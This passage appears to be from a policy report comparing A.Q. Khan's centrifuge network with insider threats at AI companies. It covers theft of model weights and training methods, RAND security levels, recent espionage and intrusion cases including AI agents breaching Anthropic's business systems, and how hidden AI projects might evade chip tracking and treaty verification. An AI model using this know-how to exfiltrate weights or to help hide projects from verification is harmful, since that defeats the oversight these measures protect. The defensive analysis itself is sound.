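North Korea's program is the clearest sign of the limits of export controls. Lair and his colleagues estimate that since 2004 it has finished halls with room for about 13,000 centrifuges. North Korea may have made some of the parts itself, which export controls could not prevent. But it also kept buying abroad, so the controls at most made its program slower and more expensive.

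## How much the stolen knowledge mattered

Specialists broadly agree on what Khan's network delivered, but not on how much difference it made. Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2005 that Iran would have been unlikely to master centrifuges without the network. In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006), they judged Pakistan's industry too weak to have developed centrifuges without extensive foreign help. According to an article from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Khan said that knowing European manufacturers had helped and that his team had working prototypes within two years.

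Other scholars think Khan mattered less. Better security at FDO might have kept centrifuges out of Iran if Albright and Hinderstein are right, but might only have delayed them if their critics are.

### Kemp's case that basic centrifuges are easy

R. Scott Kemp's 2014 article draws on the history of 21 centrifuge programs and on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, as he explained in MIT News' *3 Questions*. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal equipment and staff, and Kemp thought many or most developing countries could now match that level.

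Kemp argues that the basic centrifuge has hardly changed since the 1960s, while ordinary engineering has improved and spread. Technology was a barrier in the 1950s, but he thinks that barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Export controls can't stop a government that can make the parts at home from uncontrolled materials. He wants governments to focus on why states seek nuclear weapons, such as threats to their security or a desire for status. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but never built a bomb, which shows that motive matters as well as ability.

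American officials heard a similar argument long before Khan joined FDO. In 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, advised that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant for weapons. But the country would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly, according to the National Security Archive.

Kemp's argument is weaker for Pakistan than for Khan's later customers because, by his dates, the barrier was only starting to fall when Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975. Italy and Sweden also had much stronger industries than any of the four states that used Khan's knowledge.

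Kemp accepts one remaining difficulty, managing a research program. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the wider argument over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945.

### What documents leave out

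Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the sociology of technology at Edinburgh, argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, they argue, a later generation would have to do something close to reinventing the bomb.

They tested this partly on countries that tried to copy an existing weapon, which should have been quick if documents were enough. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it at Los Alamos. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many.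 He eventually needed many times that number, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a collection that includes a version of the article.

More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, an advantage the Soviet Union lacked. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work, but the British bomb still took five years and ended up with a different design. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment, in 1944, allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

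These delays had other causes too. The Soviet Union had to create an atomic industry in a country devastated by war, and the British team had to compete with other government projects for skilled staff. MacKenzie also acknowledges that the first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi added that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

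Fuchs's information also gave Khariton's Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had, because they knew from Fuchs which approach would work. They still had to learn how to carry it out, and Khariton said the information did not substantially reduce the number of experiments they had to do.

Pakistan got more from Khan than the Soviet Union got from Fuchs, because Khan went home and ran the laboratory himself, while Fuchs never joined the Soviet project. Khan also brought some practical experience of the work, though not of assembling whole machines.

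MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about weapons, but there is similar evidence for centrifuges. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, reports that many of Iran's machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. Iran had the parts and plenty of written information, but its engineers could not at first explain the failures. They then traced them to the way technicians handled the parts during assembly. By Carrigan's estimate, the mistake probably set Iran back by weeks. Iran's staff lacked the tacit knowledge to avoid the problem, but in this case they acquired it fairly quickly without outside help.

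Carrigan also found that most successful programs rely on their own citizens for such skills, many of whom train abroad early on, and almost never recruit foreigners for important work. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne, an American nuclear laboratory. Khan fits this pattern. Libya did the opposite, depending first on a European expert and then on Khan's network.

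### Did the network slow its customers down?

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery goes further than Kemp. *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005) found that Iran, Libya and North Korea had not been able to cut their development times significantly, and that they lacked tacit knowledge. Two decades later, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery concluded that the spread of Khan's centrifuges had slowed proliferation.

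Montgomery first points to flaws in what Khan took. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete, inaccurate, and didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or measurements. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge but dropped it for Khan's, and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans as well. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual design, while countries that developed simpler machines by themselves took two years on average.

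Because Khan's customers all used the same parts, Montgomery writes, Western agencies that had learned to recognize one country's orders could watch for the same orders elsewhere. Knowing how the centrifuges worked also helped sabotage Iran's, including with the computer virus Stuxnet. Suspicious orders of aluminium tubes also exposed North Korea's program, though he thinks governments could have made better use of the warning.

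The exposure argument is strong for Libya, since the CIA and MI6 were watching its order from inside the network. The comparison between six years and two is much weaker. The two-year average comes from countries that built simpler machines and could do so without help. Montgomery observes that the states that seek help are often the least able to use it. Such states would probably have been slow without Khan too, so their slowness doesn't show that his help held them back. Although Pakistan may have needed six years to complete its design, Khan's laboratory enriched its first uranium in less than half that time.

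Montgomery calls the overall result a success for nonproliferation, which is hard to accept in 2026. Pakistan has a nuclear arsenal, Iran was close to weapons-grade uranium before the bombing of June 2025, and Montgomery agrees that enrichment has no doubt enlarged North Korea's arsenal. The network's customers may have lost time by relying on it, but two of the three ended up with large enrichment programs.

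Montgomery and Kemp largely agree on management. Montgomery writes that personal dictatorships seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they govern badly. He cites two books by political scientists, Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016). Hymans has also asked why so few countries have nuclear weapons when a growing number could build them. Braut-Hegghammer's account of Libya describes absent scientists and broken equipment, management problems that better drawings would not have fixed.

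### The four recipients compared

The table counts the years from Khan's departure from FDO for Pakistan, and from the first known delivery for the other three.

| | Pakistan | Iran | Libya | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it received | Designs and the names of about 100 suppliers | P-1 drawings, parts for 500 machines, P-2 drawings | 20 P-1s, two P-2s, many parts, full drawings, uranium gas, weapon documents | Designs, about two dozen centrifuges, supplier lists |
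| Hands-on help | Khan ran the laboratory; European contacts helped solve problems | Meetings at which Iran asked technical questions | Training in general workshop skills, but by its own account none in running centrifuges | Reported briefings at Khan's laboratory |
| Domestic capacity | Trained scientists and army engineers; weak industry | Good universities and growing industry; by its own account only three researchers at first | Few trained people; poor maintenance | An existing plutonium program and missile industry |
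| Years to first enrichment | 2 years 4 months | About 12 | Never | Unknown; it showed a centrifuge hall about 10 years after the reported delivery |
| Outcome | Enough HEU for a bomb by 1983 to the mid-1980s | Thousands of centrifuges and 60% uranium, but no known weapon | Gave up the program in 2003 | An estimated 17,000 centrifuges in 2026 |

Libya received the widest range of goods and achieved the least. Its case shows that designs and equipment are not enough for a state that can't organize the work, but it doesn't rule out that they help a better-organized one.

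The table cannot isolate the effect of Khan's help, because the conditions for success tended to occur in the same countries. Pakistan was desperate to match India, protected its program for decades and had Khan working there full time. Libya had money, but its commitment was uncertain and its technical staff was small. Any of these differences could explain why Pakistan enriched uranium and Libya did not.

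Iran's history doesn't separate the effect of more staff from the effect of more foreign help, because both increased before it succeeded. Iran had P-1 centrifuge drawings throughout. It made little progress with three researchers and succeeded later, after putting in more effort, but between those two periods it also received parts for 500 machines.

None of the four programs is a good example of what would have happened without Khan. Libya comes closest, since by its own account the team led by its European expert never got a centrifuge to work. Pakistan's own plans for a simpler machine ended too early to tell whether they would have worked.

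### Possible, faster or steered

An insider's knowledge can enable a covert program to succeed when it would otherwise have failed, speed up one that would have succeeded anyway, or steer engineers towards a design that already works, saving them from dead ends. The evidence is best for steering, because inspectors can compare one country's machines with another's. It is much harder to establish whether a program would have succeeded without the insider.

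**Pakistan.** Khan probably saved the program several years, though nobody can measure this. Pakistan was already looking for centrifuge equipment before he came home, and with trained scientists and steady support it could probably have built a basic centrifuge eventually. But finding suppliers and testing designs from scratch would have taken time, especially given the country's weak industry.

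Khan also steered Pakistan towards a European centrifuge design, which meant building a more complicated machine. Pakistan's first highly enriched uranium may have come from China, so the date at which it could first have made a bomb may not have depended on its own centrifuges.

**Iran.** The stolen designs clearly steered Iran's program, since the machines at Natanz matched the old Urenco design. This didn't entirely benefit Iran. Montgomery notes that Iran recognized the original centrifuge as a poor one but did not test a machine based on a new design until 2009. Iran also took twelve years to get from drawings to first enrichment, which is poor evidence that the designs sped up its program.

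It remains unclear whether Iran could have built centrifuges at all without the network's help. Iran later developed its own models, so its engineers were clearly capable by then, which fits Kemp's argument. But they had learned on the P-1, as Albright and Hinderstein's argument would lead one to expect.

**Libya.** Libya could not have attempted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges without Khan's network. The network's help was not enough for the attempt to succeed, because Libya still lacked essential parts and people who could run the machines.

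**North Korea.** The country's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not make its bomb possible. He may have saved it years on enrichment. According to Montgomery, North Korea chose the better P-2 centrifuge as its model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. It had only a few samples, but its engineers could copy them. The main uncertainty is when its centrifuge work began. If that work was well under way before Khan's samples arrived, he saved the country less time.

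### What survives when the plants are bombed

The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 gave this dispute practical importance. Israeli strikes also killed several senior nuclear scientists, and Israeli officials argued that their loss would set the program back years. European governments replied that bombing could not destroy what Iran had learned.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's work gives the Israeli argument some support, especially for weapon design. Tacit knowledge is lost when the people who hold it die, unless they have passed it on, and very few people may hold it. In 1995 they wrote that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced weapon designers. A country that had never built a weapon would presumably have fewer, so each death could matter more.

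Centrifuge skills are much more widespread. Iran has been installing and repairing the machines for about two decades, which must have involved a large number of engineers and technicians. Some of what they learned is also no longer tacit. Once Iran's engineers knew why badly handled parts were destroying centrifuges, they could put the answer in an instruction sheet so that new staff would not have to rediscover it.

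*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. To make disarmament hard to reverse, a country has to dismantle all of these and let its tacit knowledge erode. Air strikes mainly destroy the materials. They may disrupt institutions for a while, but skills erode only if people stop using them and nobody replaces those who leave. Being bombed could also strengthen a government's wish for a deterrent, the motive Kemp thinks matters most.

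Kemp's two-year average is for countries building a basic centrifuge for the first time, so even a complete loss of expertise might not delay Iran for long. But Iran would start with experienced people and probably with surviving drawings. Rebuilding a large plant would take longer, because Iran would have to make or buy thousands of machines while foreign intelligence services watched for the orders. But if Iran still has its 60% uranium, a small hidden plant and a team of experienced technicians might be enough.

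## What an insider at an AI company could pass on

A company that trains large AI models has rough counterparts to most of what Khan passed on. It also has finished models, which have no close equivalent in his case. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without further development, whereas FDO's documents described machines that might produce bomb material after years of further work.

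### The items compared

| What Khan or his network passed on | Nearest counterpart at an AI company | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge drawings and manuals | Training methods, code and design documents | Some methods are short enough to explain in conversation |
| Names of about 100 suppliers | Contacts who can provide chips or cloud computing | The chip makers are well known, but access to chips is scarce |
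| Centrifuges and parts | AI chips | Few employees could remove enough chips to matter |
| Khan's own experience | Researchers who change employers | The move is usually legal |
| No close counterpart | Model weights | A finished product that anyone with access can copy |

Training methods are the best match for Khan's drawings. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, gives a rough idea of how valuable these methods are. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute (the chips and processing) needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stole a year's worth of a rival's improvements could reach the same performance with about a third of the compute.

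Some methods run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which an insider would have to copy, but others take only a few sentences to explain. Experts told the RAND team that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Nobody could have passed on the design of a P-1, with its hundred components, that way. The experts also stressed the value of knowing what does not work, which helps a recipient pursue fewer approaches, much as Klaus Fuchs's information helped Soviet bomb designers.

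Khan's supplier list spared Pakistan much of the search for suitable firms. A similar list from an AI insider would be less useful. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists four: TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung. A buyer that can't get chips legally needs someone willing to resell them or rent out computing time. An AI company's purchasing staff might know such people, but most of its researchers probably wouldn't.

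Researchers are a closer match for Khan. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI research, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. Unlike Khan, who took secrets out of the country, a researcher who accepts a better offer from a rival usually breaks no law. The researcher cannot legally take documents or reveal trade secrets, but the new employer still gets their judgment about which experiments are worth running.

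### Copying the finished product

The closest nuclear equivalent to stolen weights would be the weapons-grade uranium that, by Khan's account, China gave Pakistan in 1982. But that uranium was enough for only two bombs, whereas a thief could copy weights any number of times and sell copies while keeping the original.

The files are large but small enough to carry. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs a terabyte of storage, which fits on a pocket drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimated that the largest models already needed terabytes, and pointed out that this size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. For example, if a company's hardware let data out at no more than one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take almost 12 days to leave.

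RAND called the weights a company's "crown jewels" because they combine everything that went into the model. Without them, a rival has to pay for data, research and training. RAND cited an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost $78 million. Running such a model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, $78 million would have paid for nearly 12 trillion words of output. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND thought this was harder to protect than the weights and that a thief might be able to infer it from them.

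By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Nobody could be sure of recovering every copy, as was also true of the centrifuge designs that Khan's associates copied onto CDs.

### What a thief would still lack

Someone who stole a model's weights would first run short of compute. Running one copy takes only a modest number of chips, but running thousands at once would take a data centre. The company that trained the model would probably already have one, so it could get far more work out of the same weights.

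Training a better successor takes much more compute than running the stolen model. The Chinese company DeepSeek, often cited as proof that training can be cheap, reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for one of its models, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, analysts estimated that its total spending on hardware was well over $500 million.

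The thief would also need people who could improve the model. Many groups can run small experiments. Scher cites a study of two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop around half of the innovations used in them. But practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail at larger scale. Finding out which ones still work takes more chips, and people need experience to choose which ones to test.

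Tacit knowledge matters less for using stolen weights than for improving on them. Libya had not completed a nine-machine cascade six years after the network sent it 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges. It would probably have had much less trouble with a stolen model, because running one mostly takes ordinary software and working computers. Many engineers already have the necessary skills, since they can practise on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

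Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that weights give a thief a capability at once, while methods let the thief build several generations of models. Some methods could therefore be worth more than any single model, but only to a recipient with enough compute, data and engineering talent. A recipient without these might resell the methods, as Khan's network did with centrifuge designs.

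AI could undermine this reasoning because a model, unlike a centrifuge, can help its owner build a better one. Models can explain research, write code and run experiments, and Scher expects they may eventually do most AI research. If they do, a thief would get some of the missing expertise along with the weights. Compute might then become the main limit, but researchers disagree about how much it holds back progress. If discoveries require many large experiments, a thief with few chips would soon fall behind, even with a model that is excellent at research.

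### How fast a stolen copy would age

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Publicly available models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks.

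Doubling every 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly a tenfold increase. The table applies this rate to a hypothetical model with a 27-hour horizon, stolen on the day it becomes the best available. This is an inference from METR's trend, not a forecast by METR.

| Time since the theft | Time horizon of the best models | Stolen copy as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 100% |
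| 3 months | 48 hours | 56% |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 31% |
| 1 year | 272 hours | 10% |
| 2 years | about 2,700 hours | 1% |

The last row extends the trend far into the future, and progress may slow or speed up before then. The table also shows only how the copy compares with newer models, and the copy would still be able to do everything it could do on the day of the theft.

A company that stole an AI model to compete with its maker would soon have an outdated product. Somebody who wanted help with a particular harmful task might not care that better models existed, as long as the stolen one could do it. Khan's customers did not need the newest technology either. By the time Iran bought the P-1 centrifuge, Urenco had abandoned the design behind it, but the machine could still enrich uranium.

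Open-weight models limit how much a thief gains by stealing a closed model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If that gap holds, someone who stole one of those closed models would be about three months ahead of someone who waited and downloaded a free one. A thief could gain more by taking an unreleased model, or methods that would also help with later models.

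A stolen model could stay valuable for longer under an AI pause, meaning an agreed or imposed halt or limit on developing more capable AI. If the best models stopped improving, a stolen copy would stay on the first row of the table. It would also keep its lead over open-weight models if their developers stopped too. If the agreement required companies to shut down their strongest models, a stolen copy could be better than anything in legal use. This is also inference, but it suggests that a government planning a pause should secure the weights first. Whether a country could secretly use a stolen model to continue development would depend partly on how well other countries could detect the work.

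### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Ding took designs for the equipment that trains models, so his theft resembles Khan's more closely than a theft of model weights would.

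While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then started his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

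A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

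On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The maximum was ten years for each count. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

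Ding finished copying the documents about eight months before he resigned, but the Justice Department's account of his ventures describes plans and pitches but no working supercomputer. The stolen designs were worth less to Ding because he was still looking for backers, whereas Pakistan's government had given Khan a laboratory and army engineers.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in one of its conference rooms. It fired an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and on 9 October the authorities arrested him. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the FBI alleged that he had been nearby half a dozen times in September without authorization to use the room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

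Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, pleaded not guilty in November to a single charge of intercepting oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026). Constantin reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) that the trial would begin on 20 January.

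It is unclear whether any government was involved. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage.

On 24 November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

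Whoever planted the device could not have used it to steal a model's weights, because a trillion numbers are far too many to be read aloud. But executives might discuss research results or the company's plans, which an eavesdropper might also want and which OpenAI's assurance about weights and source code does not cover.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

Outsiders can also reach some of what an insider sees. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it did not expose weights, source code or conversations. The companies also disagreed about whether Cathedral had followed the rules for such research, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's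 Business Systems* (2026).

If Anthropic is right, its most valuable files were better protected than its office systems. That is a sensible priority, but researchers also discuss their work in messages. If Cathedral reached such messages, as it claims, that would matter more for the secrecy of Anthropic's methods than for the secrecy of its weights.

### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 study, RAND gave companies and governments a common scale for discussing such protections. Each of the scale's five levels describes a system that could probably stop a certain class of attacker, though RAND claimed only that this was plausible for the fifth level. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scale to training methods. The table lists a few of the measures at each level, which build on those of the lower levels.

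| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | For weights (2024) | For methods (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Strong login checks, encrypted disks | Threat detection on key devices |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | Informal need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Fewer people with access, two independent layers of security | Formal compartments, screening of new staff |
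| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers | Two people present for the most sensitive material, strict travel rules |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network except for production use, eight layers | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, housing on site |

RAND said in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that developing the missing measures might take about five years. The 32 experts it interviewed mostly agreed on the first two levels but not on the highest. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

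An insider like Khan is hard to place on this scale. RAND put insiders at level 3 with criminal groups because defending against either requires a similar investment. But Khan went on to work for a government, and a government can also plant or recruit an employee. To protect methods, the 2026 study relies on compartments at level 4 that limit such a person to one area of research, but it says detecting insiders remains difficult. FDO would have failed even the informal need-to-know test at level 2.

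The two upper levels reduce productivity in a way that FDO's security rules did not, because AI researchers often have to combine ideas from different projects and strict compartments would prevent this. The experts in the 2026 study generally accepted that high security works and that it greatly reduces productivity, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth that loss. Only one of the study's 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, and the study did not estimate the harm from any particular theft, so it is a better guide to how secrets get out than to how much companies should give up to keep them.

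### What laboratories reported in 2026

Companies have good reason not to publish their defences in detail, so outsiders have to judge those defences mostly from incidents and brief announcements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought many developers probably already had the first two levels in place for their methods. They thought an ordinary company could reach level 3 but might need government help to reach level 4 or 5.

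OpenAI responded quickly to the recording device. It said it had used its own AI models to trace the device and identify the employee who planted it, and it referred the matter to the FBI. The arrest came nine days after the discovery, whereas Khan stayed at FDO for two months after officials had him taken off centrifuge work. Still, the room at OpenAI had no camera until after the discovery, and the visits alleged in September had not led anyone to stop the employee.

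On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic evidently thought its protections needed more work before it trained a stronger model, but the delay doesn't show which RAND level it had reached or was aiming for.

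Five days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They were applying the need-to-know principle to discoveries that an employee might be able to remember without copying a file. But since both companies made such discoveries independently, others may do the same even if nobody leaks anything.

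AI assistants make need-to-know rules harder to enforce. Companies give them wide access to internal code so they can help with programming, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the assistants might reveal restricted material to employees who aren't allowed to see it. Khan saw papers outside his own work because FDO needed a translator. An assistant with access to everything could cause a similar leak while answering an ordinary question, unless the company limits its answers to what each employee is allowed to know.

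## Secret AI projects and the insiders who might reveal them

Some critics of an AI pause think it would make AI more dangerous by driving research into secret projects. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued this in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear in countries that paused and to train their models on hardware in countries that had not. These laboratories would probably care less about safety than legal ones. The least cautious researchers would also join employers in countries without a pause, and remote work might let them do so without leaving home.

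Belrose doubted that every government would sign a treaty, and thought some might sign and cheat. Enforcement would get harder each year as hardware became cheaper, and law-abiding safety researchers would have to test their ideas on old models. The last objection is weaker at the end of 2026, because the models available for study are far better than GPT-4. But a hidden project could start from the same models, by downloading open ones or stealing the weights of closed ones.

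### Would a hidden project fall behind?

Campaigners for a pause in AI development accept that some work might continue in secret. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* argues that governments could detect large-scale development by tracking sales of AI chips. Others argue that a hidden project would be small and slow, and that its own staff might expose it.

Scher guesses that if frontier AI research became a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors avoid breaking the law. He calls the figure speculative. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000. Ten per cent of that is 500 people, slightly more than the 470 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-5. So even after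 such a fall, a government that gathered all the remaining researchers in one place could staff a leading laboratory.

A large project would need a lot of power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI computing, draw about 130 megawatts. A government could perhaps generate that much in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

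Chip records narrow the search for secret AI projects but can't rule them out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. According to the paper, hiding a site with 100,000 H100s or their equivalent would be difficult but not impossible. A million chips could fill ten such sites.

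Governments might also hide data centres under the sea or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, but only under demanding conditions. Heat sensors would rarely find the site, though underwater microphones might. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass the digging off as mining, but the finished site might be easier to detect.

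These methods work much less well against small projects. At the same power per chip, 16 H100s draw only about 21 kilowatts, and developers needed fewer than eight such chips for around half of the innovations in the two models that Scher discusses. Better methods and chips would also reduce the power that large projects need. Scher and colleagues use a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and chips have been getting about 1.6 times more efficient each year. If both trends continued, a training run that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 27 megawatts after one year and just over 1 megawatt after three. Banning large training runs would therefore not be enough for long, which is why the draft agreement also restricts research into training methods and chips.

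Scher and colleagues expect some staff of a hidden project to fear superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, and to report the project for that reason. But if Belrose is right that the least cautious researchers would join such a project, few of the staff would have this fear.

### What Khan's case adds to each side

Khan gained his expertise in a legitimate commercial project and used it in a secret military one. Membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not keep Iran and Libya from cheating by buying from him. Khan gave up a job he could have kept, but a pause in AI development could put thousands of trained people out of work at once. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a model for giving AI researchers other work. It was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

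Other parts of the case support defenders of the pause. Iran assigned three researchers to centrifuges and took about twelve years to test one successfully. Libya never got a cascade running. Pakistan was much faster, but it had to buy so much abroad that by 1976 Britain suspected it was building an enrichment plant.

The Khan case gives little reason to hope that staff will object to a secret project. None of the known warnings came from Khan's employees at Kahuta. Frits Veerman worked for the laboratory Khan was stealing from, and the Tinners became CIA informants mainly for money and out of fear. Pakistan's scientists believed they were protecting their country from India. A government could likewise describe a hidden AI project as protection against a rival that was probably cheating too.

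### What the 2025 draft agreement offers insiders

The draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition against superintelligence. A technical body would collect information, and an executive council, with those two countries as its first members, would make the main decisions.

The draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including contractors, suppliers and officials, and also protects their families. Member governments would have to prevent retaliation, offer asylum and arrange safe travel. Non-disclosure agreements could not stop a report, and mistreating a whistleblower would itself count as a violation. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, either in their own country or to the technical body. The IAEA's safeguards contain no comparable protection.

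These rules would have helped Veerman by giving him somebody to tell outside the Dutch government and FDO, his employer, which had reasons to bury his warning and later dismissed him. But the Dutch security service heard his specific account in September 1976 and did not pass it to anyone who could open a case. Under the draft, the executive council must consider the information put before it, but it may decide to do nothing.

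The draft also has a weakness that could endanger whistleblowers. It requires the technical body to protect their identities, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese or American researcher who reported a secret project at home might therefore be reporting it to the government that ran it. Leaving out the researcher's name might not help if only a few people knew the details.

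Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, have a similar problem. The council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Once the council called an inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, yet no member has ever asked for one.

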